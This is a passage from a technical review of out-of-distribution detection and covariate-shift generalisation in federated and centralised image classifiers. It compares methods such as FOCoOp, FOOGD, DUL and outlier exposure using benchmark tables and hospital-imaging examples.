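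With 100 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round, FOCoOp classified 94.10% of ordinary images correctly. This was slightly more than with ten clients, but brightening the images lowered accuracy by 12 points rather than 2. Switching to the smaller ResNet50 image encoder lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.85% to 60.94%, so much of FOCoOp's accuracy comes from the pretrained network. FOCoOp still outperformed the three other methods tested with that encoder.

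FOCoOp also did better on other shifts. Averaged over 19 corruptions of CIFAR-100, it reached 79.58%, against 77.05% for FedGalLoP, a federated version of a method that learns several diverse prompts. The paper's PromptFolio figures for this test are the same as another method's, so they cannot be used. With three other OUT datasets (species, scenes and places), FOCoOp's FPR95 was between 17% and 24%, while every rival's was at least 34%. For textures, the appendix gives FOCoOp's FPR95 as 15.97%, but the main results give 19.50%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

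FedGalLoP, however, outperformed FOCoOp on OxfordPets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. Its accuracy was 99.09%, compared with 98.74% for FOCoOp, and its FPR95 was 1.70%, compared with 5.52%.

The ablations remove either the separation of prompts on the clients or the correction on the server:

| Variant | IN-C accuracy, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | IN-C accuracy, TinyImageNet | FPR95, TinyImageNet |
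|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FOCoOp | 91.47 | 19.50 | 83.56 | 21.73 |
| Without client separation | 89.06 | 27.31 | 78.16 | 31.09 |
| Without server correction | 85.09 | 37.01 | 80.29 | 28.48 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the server step matters more, which is true on CIFAR-100 but not on TinyImageNet. No variant removes only the worst-case perturbation, so its contribution is unknown.

The experiments also don't directly test whether the server step stops clients from treating each other's classes as unknown, which is its main purpose. As in FOSTER's evaluation, all the OUT images come from classes that no client has. The FOCoOp paper, like those on FOOGD and FedSDWC, doesn't report how many IN-C images were refused.

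The paper also does not specify whether the detection score includes the OUT prompts. Suppose a texture photograph has a similarity of 0.22 to one known class, 0.15 to each of three others and 0.25 to an OUT prompt. With τ = 0.01, the top probability among the known classes is 4.7% if the softmax includes the OUT prompt and 99.7% if it does not.

### What pretraining changes

A class can be new to every client and still be common in CLIP's training data. Liao and colleagues describe OOD samples as unseen in CLIP's pretraining or in the clients' tuning data, but CLIP probably saw textures and scenes among its 400 million pretraining images, which came from many sources. In *Federated Cross-Modal Style-Aware Prompt Generation* (2025), untuned CLIP was given the names of classes that no client had trained on and classified their images with an average accuracy of 75.08% over nine datasets. FOCoOp's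 detector therefore has a different task from FOOGD's, whose networks were trained from scratch. CLIP's encoders may already place the unknown class well away from the known ones.

WordNet adds to this advantage because it contains names for many species, objects and places, so some OUT prompts may start with the names of classes in the test data. The paper does not list the selected names. According to *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, a fixed set of such names covers the space of unknown classes only sparsely and does not adapt when the images change. FOCoOp's learned vectors can partly compensate for this, but FOCoOp trains them only on images of known classes.

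Liao and colleagues' tables do not include an untuned CLIP model, which would show how much FOCoOp adds. Results elsewhere suggest that it would be a strong baseline. On ImageNet, *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 42.82% for untuned CLIP with maximum concept matching, and 48.58% after CoOp tuned its prompts on one image per class. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, *Federated Cross-Modal Style-Aware Prompt Generation* reports that untuned CLIP correctly classified 97.37% of images from the clients' own classes, while FOCoOp reached 87.89% on the same dataset in Liao and colleagues' tests. The splits differ, but the gap is large enough that tuning from randomly initialised vectors may have made CLIP worse there.

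Much of the performance on new visual styles also comes from pretraining. On DomainNet, where each client held one style and the test used a style that none of them had, FOCoOp averaged 87.68%. PromptFL, which trains one set of prompts with FedAvg, averaged 86.72%, although it was more than 20 points behind FOCoOp on CIFAR-100 with separate classes.

For these reasons, FOCoOp's scores are not directly comparable with FOOGD's. The OUT images also differ, since FOOGD's main results used scenes instead of textures. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, FOCoOp had higher IN-C accuracy and lower FPR95 than FedRoD with FOOGD, but FedAvg with FOOGD had the lowest FPR95 of the three. Liao and colleagues consider FOOGD hard to apply to large pretrained models. However, FOOGD's score model had already worked on frozen features, so a federation could train one on the output of CLIP's image encoder and compare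 the two detectors on the same network.

Pretraining on a broad category helps less when known and unknown classes look nearly alike. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested how well pretrained image features recognise individual dwarf statues and reject statues missing from the reference set. At a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues, CLIP's features also accepted 67.4% of unknown ones, while those of DINOv3, a model pretrained on images alone, accepted 21.6%. Text pretraining also showed no clear advantage in one medical comparison. In *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026), four CLIP-type models separated sick from healthy patients with AUROCs of 94.0% to 99.0%, compared with 97.0% for a vision-only model, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

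### Federated prompts since FOCoOp

Later work on federated prompts has mostly focused on accuracy. Liao et al. (2025), in *FLiP*, compared 13 methods on 12 datasets and found that none was best in every situation and that adapted centralised methods were competitive. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time*, address the sharp drop in accuracy that personalised prompts can show on unseen domains.

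Sharing prompts does not always help. *FedRAPP* (2026) tunes prompts on unlabelled images while the model is in use. Over nine datasets with non-IID clients, clients that adapted alone using one of its two local tuning methods averaged 66.51%. This was better than every earlier federated method in the comparison, though FedRAPP itself reached 67.68%. Liao and colleagues' FOCoOp experiments do not include a baseline of clients working alone, which would be particularly informative when each client holds separate classes.

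*Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (2026) uses a detector to detect when a client has moved on to a new set of classes, so that it can add prompts for them. The detector is not used to refuse individual images.

*PromptGate* (Nesturi, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring both goals on medical images. Its system filters unlabelled images before experts label them. It uses BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, and gives each known class and a single "OOD" class both global and local prompt vectors. Unlike FOCoOp, it trains on OUT images that experts have labelled as such.

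They tested it on skin images from four centres, with eight known classes and OUT images from other skin datasets. Untuned BiomedCLIP, with "Unknown or artifact" as the text for the OUT class, recognised only 0.5% of the OUT images, compared with 98.2% after tuning. Writing eight fixed descriptions of unknown images instead of one had helped very little, which suggests that names chosen in advance, such as FOCoOp's, may also be a poor match for the unknown images found in a clinic. Local prompts alone recognised slightly more OUT images (98.8%) than prompts with a global part, perhaps because artefacts differ between centres.

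Average per-class accuracy on the known skin conditions rose from 27.5% to only 42.0%. Nesturi and colleagues therefore recommend using the tuned model as a filter and a separate classifier for the diagnosis.

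## Experiments on whether detection and generalisation conflict

Most of the federated experiments compare complete systems, so they rarely show whether better detection reduces accuracy on shifted images. Researchers can isolate this effect in experiments on one machine by training one classifier further for detection and measuring how its accuracy changes.

### The cost of training with outliers

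Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, compared an ordinary classifier with seven methods that train on outliers. Five of them fine-tune the ordinary classifier, while POEM and DPN train a new network from scratch. The known data were CIFAR-10 images, and the outliers for training came from ImageNet-RC, a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The IN-C images were test images with Gaussian noise, and the OUT images came from six datasets of house numbers, textures and scenes. These are the averages over five runs, in per cent:

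| Method | IN accuracy | IN-C accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax detector | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| Energy training | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| POEM | 94.32 | 78.89 | 3.32 |
| DPN | 95.69 | 85.52 | 4.28 |
| WOODS | 96.01 | 80.14 | 7.12 |
| SCONE | 95.96 | 78.80 | 7.02 |
| DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |

Energy training raises the energy of outliers above that of labelled images. POEM selects the outliers that are hardest to distinguish from known classes. DPN estimates a distribution over class probabilities. DUL is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

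All six older methods that train on outliers detected unknown classes much better than the ordinary classifier but lost accuracy on noisy images. Outlier exposure lost the most, nearly 15 points. Its accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so the problem would not have shown up in a test without noise. The comparison is unfair to SCONE, which was given outliers but none of the unlabelled noisy images it needs.

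In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the outlier loss. Without it, the error on noisy images was 9.55% and FPR95 was 35.15%. A weight of 0.0005 lowered FPR95 to 8.36% but raised the error to 13.58%. Increasing the weight a thousandfold lowered FPR95 only to 5.60%, while the error rose to 18.53%. For energy training, the smallest weight lowered FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69% without increasing the error. These errors don't match the main results, where the ordinary classifier's error was 12.65%, but within this test the first reductions in FPR95 added little or no error per point, and the last few points added much more.

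The increase in error from outlier exposure also depended on the type of corruption. Averaged over 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, the error rose from 23.64% to 32.42%. It rose only from 5.09% to 5.82% on brightened images, but from 42.35% to 81.99% on images behind simulated frosted glass.

The choice of outliers may explain part of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues state that outliers should share no classes with the known data, but they describe ImageNet-RC as covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many breeds of dog. If those images stayed in, the classifier learned to be confident about dogs from CIFAR-10 and uncertain about dogs from ImageNet. It could tell the two sets of dogs apart only by small differences in image quality, which noise and frosted-glass blur would disturb.

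With a different outlier set, TIN-597, outlier exposure raised the error on noisy images by 6.8 points instead of 14.8. But it raised the error on JPEG-compressed images from 18.61% to 41.25%, compared with 21.37% when the outliers came from ImageNet-RC. The classifier may have learned to treat particular image flaws as signs of an outlier.

The conflict almost disappeared when the known data were 200 ImageNet classes and the outliers came from the other 800. No method lost more than 1.6 points of accuracy on shifted images. But the older outlier methods also did not improve detection much. None had a lower FPR95 than the ordinary classifier, which reached 51.62% with its highest raw class score as the detection score.

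### A lower bound on the loss under covariate shift

Zhang and colleagues explain the lost accuracy with a theorem. Let ℓ be the outlier-exposure loss on an OUT image. For a classifier with K classes, the theorem states that

cross-entropy on IN-C ≥ A − √2 · E √(ℓ − log K) − 2d.

The left side is the usual classification loss, averaged over covariate-shifted images. The E on the right is the average over OUT images. Since ℓ equals log K for a uniform output, the square root measures how far the output is from uniform. The number d measures how differently classifiers can behave on IN-C and OUT images, and A is a constant that does not depend on training.

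The proof first shows that if a classifier's outputs are nearly uniform on OUT images and d is small, its outputs on IN-C images must be fairly close to uniform too. A nearly uniform output gives the correct class a low probability, so the cross-entropy is high.

For ten classes, log K is 2.303. If every IN-C image has one certain label and the network is able to give uniform outputs everywhere, the formula for A in the appendix gives 0.8. If ℓ is the same for every OUT image, the lower bound takes these values:

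| Detection loss ℓ | Bound with d = 0 | Bound with d = 0.2 | Bound with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.803 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 2.503 | 0.17 | −0.23 | −1.83 |
| 2.403 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −1.65 |
| 2.323 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.40 |
| 2.303 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.20 |

With d = 0, the bound rises to 0.8 as the detection loss falls towards its minimum. Negative entries give no information because cross-entropy is never negative, and every entry in the d = 1 column is negative.

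The difference between two classifiers on a set of images is how much their outputs differ on average, from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap. Each pair of classifiers that the network could represent has a difference on IN-C images and a difference on OUT images, and d is the largest value of the first minus the second for any pair. If the network can tell noisy cats from house numbers, two versions of it could agree on every house number and disagree completely on every noisy cat, so d would be 1.

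Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because some unknown classes closely resemble known ones. But d depends on all OUT images, not just those that resemble known classes. For a very flexible network, d approaches 1 minus the overlap between the two distributions of images. The bound can be positive only if d is below 0.4, which requires an overlap of more than 60%. Noisy photographs of animals and vehicles surely overlap much less than that with house numbers, textures and scenes, so the theorem does not explain the losses measured on those datasets. The mechanism is still plausible, because a trained network's uncertainty may carry over to noisy images even when that of another version of the same network would not.

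The theorem also limits cross-entropy, not accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 45% and each of the nine others about 6% has a cross-entropy of 0.8, the highest value in the table, but labels every image correctly.

Energy-based detectors don't directly require uniform outputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that energy training still moves outputs towards uniformity, because its gradient lowers the largest class score most. In their experiment, energy training with ImageNet-RC raised the average entropy of predictions on shifted CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 1.05, where 2.303 would mean uniform outputs. With TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14, but accuracy on noisy images still fell by 3.7 points, so uncertainty is unlikely to be the only cause of the lost accuracy.

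### Decoupled uncertainty learning

DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning) separates the uncertainty that the detector uses from the class probabilities. For each image, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over that image's possible class probabilities. The mean of the distribution gives the prediction, and its spread gives the detection score.

With two classes, cat and dog, an image with parameters of 90 and 10 has a mean probability of 90% for "cat", with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An image with parameters of 9 and 1 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 9 points. The classifier answers "cat" for both images, but the detector can reject the second because its standard deviation is larger.

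DUL starts from an ordinary trained classifier and fine-tunes it to minimise, in the simplest version,

cross-entropy + λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p ‖ p₀).

The cross-entropy applies to labelled images and the other two terms to outliers. The spread for an outlier, measured by differential entropy, is h, and h₀ is its value before fine-tuning. The second term pushes h to at least m above h₀. The third keeps the class probabilities p close to their original values p₀. If the original classifier gave an outlier a 90% probability of being a cat, ordinary outlier exposure would push this towards 10%, while DUL would leave it near 90% and widen the distribution around it.

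On noisy CIFAR-10 images, DUL kept the accuracy of the ordinary classifier and cut FPR95 from 41.96% to 5.89%. Its average error over the 15 corruptions was 23.71%, compared with 23.64% for the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, DUL reached 56.27% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 12.49%. POEM had a lower FPR95 of 9.89%, but its accuracy was only 42.18%. On the 200 ImageNet classes, DUL raised accuracy on shifted images from the ordinary classifier's 74.84% to 75.59% and cut FPR95 from 58.23% to 49.14%.

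Zhang and colleagues also added the third term to two older losses. With energy training, accuracy on noisy images rose from 79.03% to 87.45%, while FPR95 rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. With outlier exposure, accuracy rose from 72.57% to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. (Zhang and colleagues describe this gain in accuracy as insubstantial, which contradicts their figures.) Outlier exposure depends on changing the class probabilities on outliers, which the added term prevents. Energy can change while the probabilities stay the same, so energy training is compatible with the added term.

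But DUL's accuracy figures count every noisy image, including those that its detector would refuse. Zhang and colleagues treat the high spread on covariate-shifted images as a success. With ImageNet-RC outliers, the average differential entropy, which measures the spread, rose from −21.23 on clean images to −16.96 under moderate noise and −14.58 under strong noise. Since the detector refuses images with a high spread, it would probably refuse more noisy images than clean ones. So although DUL removed the conflict from the classifier, some of it may remain in the detector.

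### Neural collapse

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, looked for the conflict in the features. In neural collapse, which often appears late in training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class means move as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. The classifier's weights line up with these means, so classifying an image amounts to choosing the class with the nearest mean. For the hospitals' four labels, the means would form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

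Compact clusters leave more empty space between classes, which can make the features of unknown classes easier to distinguish. But they discard differences within a class, such as the length of a dog's fur, that might be useful for other tasks. Harun and colleagues measured both effects in each layer of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across layers and four other datasets, stronger collapse (tighter clustering) correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse generalisation (−0.60).

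In this study, "generalisation" means what is usually called transfer. Harun and colleagues froze the network, trained a new classifier on its features with labelled images of other classes, and measured the error on those classes. This would correspond to teaching the hospitals' network to diagnose the fungal infection from labelled examples, not to recognising pneumonia in images from a new scanner. A feature that is useless for the original labels can still help transfer, but losing it need not reduce accuracy under covariate shift.

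Their remedy is to use different layers for the two goals. The encoder, which forms the main part of the network, trains with an extra loss that increases the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in the batch. This counteracts collapse. Behind the encoder is a projector, two further layers whose fixed weights encourage collapse. Transfer uses the features from the encoder, while detection and ordinary classification use the whole network. These are the average errors over eight datasets, in per cent:

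| Network | Transfer error, plain network | Transfer error, new encoder | FPR95, plain network | FPR95, new projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.54 | 41.85 | 94.92 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18 | 49.42 | 47.72 | 97.40 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.68 | 52.63 | 90.17 | 83.16 |

In VGG17, using either layer for both goals would have been worse. The encoder's features gave an FPR95 of 87.62%, and the projector's gave a transfer error of 66.36%. Using a separate layer for each goal therefore improved both results, but with an FPR95 of 65%, the detector still accepted most unknown images.

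Collapse doesn't account for all of the gains. In the small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, the new projector's clusters were less compact than those of the plain network, but detection improved. In VGG17, much of the better transfer came from replacing batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the current batch, with a method that treats each image separately. This change alone lowered the transfer error from 51.96% to 41.85% and FPR95 from 69.47% to 65.10%. So weaker collapse in the encoder did not have to make detection worse in the projector.

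### Outlier exposure on other photographs

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on both natural and artificial changes. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, one normally and one with TIN-597 as outliers and a weight of 0.5 on the outlier loss. They repeated both runs with three random seeds.

The generalisation tests used the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 and photographs from two other collections, CINIC-10 and STL-10, leaving out the STL-10 class that CIFAR-10 lacks. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these tests. The conflict therefore also occurs when photographs of known classes come from another source, which resembles a change of hospital more closely than added noise does.

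The detection tests used six OUT datasets: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures and places. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of them but not on the handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. A federation could therefore lose accuracy by training on outliers and still fail to detect the unknown class it encounters.

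Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly in this experiment, but it stayed within 0.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' test with the same outliers and weight. Li and colleagues trained with outliers from the start, while Zhang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a finished classifier, which may have preserved more of what it had learned. The networks also differed, so the cause is unclear.

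### Can the two goals help each other?

Networks with higher ordinary accuracy are often better at both detection and generalisation. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones generally had a higher AUROC with the softmax detector. They also cite a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that ordinary accuracy closely tracks accuracy under covariate shift. But this is a comparison between networks, so it does not show the effect of training a given network for better detection. Among networks with an accuracy above about 75%, AUROC varied more on a difficult set of unknown classes, and some of the best networks had seen similar images during pretraining.

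A detector can also avoid harming generalisation by leaving the classifier's training unchanged. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested methods that adjust a trained network's activations to improve the detection score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, these methods kept average accuracy at the unmodified network's level. One version of the paper's own method gained accuracy on contrast changes but lost it on other corruptions.

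Covariate shift can still make such a detector worse at detection. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), known and unknown images arrived together under the same shift, as they would from a new scanner. Detectors that relied on the distribution of the training data fell to an AUROC of around 50%, no better than guessing. The paper's method, DART, adapts to the incoming images and raised AUROC by at least 9 points over existing methods on shifted ImageNet data.

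Generalisation might also harm detection directly. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that more training images did not always improve detection by CLIP models tuned on a few examples per class. It suggests that tuned CLIP generalises so strongly that it becomes overconfident on unknown classes. That would matter for FOCoOp, but the experiment did not isolate this effect from other possible causes.

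In federated learning, FLood uses detection to improve classification. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Dual-Weighting Framework for Federated Learning via Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the idea that an image with low confidence under the current model shows where a client's data differ from the rest. Each client computes an energy-based confidence score for every training image in a batch and flags those below a threshold. It then multiplies the loss on flagged images by

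200 · (1 − cos(πt / 1000)),

where t is the round. This factor starts at zero, because the scores are unreliable early in training, and reaches 400 in round 1,000, where it stays. (By the published formula, the default threshold flags 70% of each batch, but the paper's discussion of the threshold implies 30%.) The server also uses the scores. It gives more weight to clients whose models are more confident on their own data, in addition to the usual weight for the amount of data.

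Ling and colleagues tested FLood with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. On CIFAR-10 in the uneven setting (α = 0.1), FLood reached 84.43% accuracy, compared with 72.79% for FedAvg and 75.75% for the best of the nine other methods. With α = 1, FLood's lead over FedAvg shrank to 2.5 points. In the uneven setting, weighting only the images gave 82.71% and changing only the server's weights gave 74.46%, so most of the gain came from weighting the images.

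This is good evidence that detection scores can help a federation train on non-IID data. It is much weaker evidence that detection and generalisation support each other, because Ling and colleagues measured only accuracy on ordinary test images. The flagged images all have known labels, and FLood trains the classifier to label them correctly. This might also make the classifier more confident on unknown classes, which would make detection worse. Ling and colleagues also didn't compare FLood with a method that gives more weight to images with a high classification loss, so the gain may come from concentrating on difficult images rather than from using detection scores specifically.

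### What carries over to federated learning

Zhang and colleagues' bound barely constrains FOOGD, because FOOGD doesn't train its classifier to be uncertain on OUT images and its detector doesn't use the class probabilities. If the classifier gives an image of a house number a 91% probability of being a cat and 1% for each of the nine other classes, the detection loss ℓ is 4.15 and the bound is negative even with d = 0. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis does not directly apply to detectors with a separate output branch on a shared feature extractor, and that such detectors may need an analysis of how features are learned.

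FOOGD's classifier and score model share a feature extractor, but the published algorithm keeps it fixed while the score model trains, so the detection loss cannot directly harm the classifier's features. The regulariser can affect detection by changing those features, although it lowered FPR95 in the ablation. Harun and colleagues' findings suggest that the regulariser could harm detection, because it resists feature collapse, and collapse went with better detection in their networks. One way to test this would be to train a second score model on a later, more collapsed layer and compare the two detectors.

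Training with outliers is riskier in a federation than on one machine because one client's outliers can belong to another client's known classes, as they do by design in FOSTER. The outliers then overlap with the known data, which is where Zhang and colleagues' argument is strongest. FOSTER's personal classifiers limit the damage, but its experiments did not test the shared model on shifted images.

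A federated version of DUL could address part of this problem. A hospital without tuberculosis patients would preserve the shared model's diagnosis for tuberculosis features and increase only their spread. However, its detector would learn to refuse tuberculosis cases, so the model would retain the diagnosis but not report it. DUL would need outliers from classes that no client has, which are hard to obtain in a federation.

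The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the choice of test images. FOOGD's main results use brightened images, the corruption on which outlier exposure lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A federated method could lose little accuracy on brightened images but much more on noisy ones. FedATOL lost accuracy on brightened images, but it lost slightly more on ordinary ones, so its problem was probably not specific to covariate shift.

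### Conflicts of principle and conflicts of losses

A simple inequality shows when the goals must conflict. Suppose a detector decides from an image's features, and let a be the share of IN-C images it accepts and b the share of OUT images it accepts. Then

a − b ≤ D,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that IN-C features and OUT features fall in any one region. If D = 0.4, a detector that accepts 95% of the known diseases on the new scanner must also accept at least 55% of the fungal infections. No training loss or threshold can avoid this while the features stay the same.

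Better features can increase D, but only as far as the images allow. If the infection looks exactly like pneumonia on an X-ray, even a perfect extractor cannot separate them. If D is close to 1, the inequality allows a detector to accept almost all known diseases and refuse almost all unknown ones.

The 15-point drop in accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came mainly from a conflict between training losses. Noisy photographs of cats are easy to tell from house numbers, and DUL detected unknown classes about as well as outlier exposure without reducing the classifier's accuracy. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy because it used the class probabilities both to identify the class and to signal that no class fits. Any training outliers that belonged to known classes would have made this problem worse.

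Li and colleagues advise researchers to choose deliberately between generalisation and detection. This advice is sound if the detector is meant to identify covariate shift from the classifier's probabilities. If those probabilities are the same whichever scanner took the image, they cannot reveal a new scanner. The two goals conflict less when the aim is to detect unknown classes, because a separate detection score can change while the diagnosis stays the same.

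But a detector should refuse some covariate-shifted images even though their class is known. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that a shift can make the classification task ill-posed without changing the set of labels. For example, an X-ray of pneumonia may be too blurred for any radiologist to diagnose. The objective used for FOOGD would still count it as IN-C and reward a lucky guess, while a careful hospital would want the detector to refuse it.

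## Which shifted inputs a detector should refuse: benchmarks and hospital images

The objective behind FOOGD and FedSDWC assumes that a model should classify images of known classes however they look, and refuse images of unknown classes. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) instead counted images of known classes in an unfamiliar style as inputs to refuse, along with images of unknown classes. Its classifier was trained on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet. The detector reached an AUROC of 69.8% on photographs of other classes, 84.5% on sketches of the 173 known classes and 89.1% on sketches of other classes. The 84.5% is a success by that paper's definition but a failure if the model was supposed to classify the sketches, because the detector tended to score sketches of known classes as more anomalous than photographs of unknown ones.

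### Full-spectrum evaluation

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a test in which the detector has to accept both IN and IN-C images and refuse only OUT images. The measures stay the same, but the shifted IN-C images now count as known, so FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of IN and IN-C images together.

One of their three benchmarks uses a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The IN-C images are 26,032 house numbers from SVHN and 9,298 digits from another collection, USPS. (House numbers were OUT data for the CIFAR-10 classifiers in earlier sections, but here they show known classes.) These are the results for the maximum softmax probability, in per cent:

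| OUT dataset | FPR95 without IN-C | FPR95 with IN-C | AUROC without IN-C | AUROC with IN-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST (letters) | 43.09 | 99.97 | 88.77 | 32.54 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.54 | 99.90 | 99.44 | 39.71 |
| Textures | 2.43 | 94.89 | 99.34 | 64.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.05 | 98.01 | 98.68 | 52.22 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 9.92 | 98.68 | 98.19 | 50.22 |

The detector is the same in both tests. But the test set has only 10,000 ordinary MNIST images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of all known images must accept at least 93.6% of the shifted ones, and a threshold that loose accepts nearly everything. With letters as the OUT data, the detector rated the known digit as more suspect than the letter in about two-thirds of all digit-letter pairs.

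The fall probably overstates the detector's faults. A network trained only on handwritten digits is likely to misread many house numbers, so some refusals that the benchmark counts as errors would have prevented wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector based only on style. It uses the means and standard deviations of the activations in the network's first layer, which reflect contrast and texture more than shape. When the test contained no IN-C images, this detector had an FPR95 of 0.78% on letters and at most 0.02% on the five other OUT datasets. A detector can therefore do almost perfectly on the conventional version of this test without recognising that any class is unknown.

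Their proposed detector, SEM, subtracts the style from the rest:

SEM(x) = log p(features) − log p(style),

where Gaussian mixtures estimate both densities and a low value means refusal. Suppose an ordinary pneumonia X-ray has log densities of −20 for its features and −8 for its style, which gives −12. The new scanner lowers both by 7, and the result is still −12. A fungal infection on the old scanner lowers only the first, to −27, and the result falls to −19. The subtraction is exact only if style and content are independent.

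With IN-C images in the test, SEM cut FPR95 on letters to 10.93%, but its FPR95 on textures, objects and scenes still averaged 92.50%. On the conventional test, it accepted 90.69% of textures, compared with 2.43% for the softmax probability. Unknown inputs often look different from known ones, and a detector that discards style can't use that difference.

Another benchmark resembles the hospital example. The classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank, and the IN-C images are X-rays of COVID-19 patients from two other sources. With CT scans as OUT data, the softmax probability had an AUROC of 11.31%, far worse than guessing, while SEM reached 99.51%. However, CT scans and bone X-rays are much easier to tell from chest X-rays than a new lung disease would be. The two outside sources also contributed only 375 images, all positive for COVID-19.

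The problem has persisted beyond these small networks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended full-spectrum evaluation to ImageNet, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* still used this evaluation in 2026. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a benchmark of aerial and satellite images, found that detectors often mistake shifted images of known classes for unknown ones.

Choosing a new threshold for the new scanner may not help much. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* tested seven common detectors on heavily corrupted images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known images, the detectors also accepted, on average, between 77% and 85% of the unknown ones.

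### A good FPR95 with few correct diagnoses

A paper could report 96% accuracy on IN-C images and an FPR95 of 10% for a system that correctly diagnoses 36% of known cases from a new scanner. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of IN images, 10% of OUT images and 40% of IN-C images, and the classifier is right on 90% of the IN-C images that the detector accepts. FPR95 is then 10%, a good result by the standards of the earlier sections. Of 1,000 known cases from the new scanner, 400 get a label and 360 get the correct one. The usual IN-C accuracy ignores the detector, so it could be as high as 96% if the classifier would have been right on all 600 refused images.

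Full-spectrum evaluation reveals this failure only if the test set contains enough shifted images. With 9,500 IN images and 500 IN-C images, a detector can accept every IN image and refuse every IN-C image while still accepting 95% of the known images, so its full-spectrum FPR95 could be excellent. It is safer to report the acceptance rates for IN, IN-C and OUT images separately, at one threshold, and the share of all IN-C images that the system accepts and labels correctly. The FOOGD experiments lack this measurement.

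### Shifts by degree

Both conventions divide images into known and unknown classes, but the boundary can be arbitrary. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a benchmark that treats "African elephant" as known and "African bush elephant" as unknown. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of sand turns a pile into a heap. They propose measuring how far each image has shifted.

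Their measure uses a learned rotation to split an image's CLIP feature vector into two halves, one for content and one for appearance. They trained the rotation on text because it is easy to write pairs of phrases that differ only in the object or only in the style. An image's semantic shift is its distance from its near neighbours in ImageNet-1K, computed in the content half, and its covariate shift is the same distance computed in the appearance half. They divided each shift into eight levels and sorted about 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet-21K into a grid of 64 groups.

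The split is good but imperfect. The content half classified 67.49% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, compared with 70.11% for the full vector. The appearance half classified 7.31% correctly, while guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

Long and colleagues then tested detectors for an ImageNet-1K classifier, using one group at a time as OUT data. They repeated the test on generated images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass, because ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, when a shift increases by one level:

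| Detector | Content, photographs | Appearance, photographs | Content, generated | Appearance, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far features lie from the class means, relative to their usual spread, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients.

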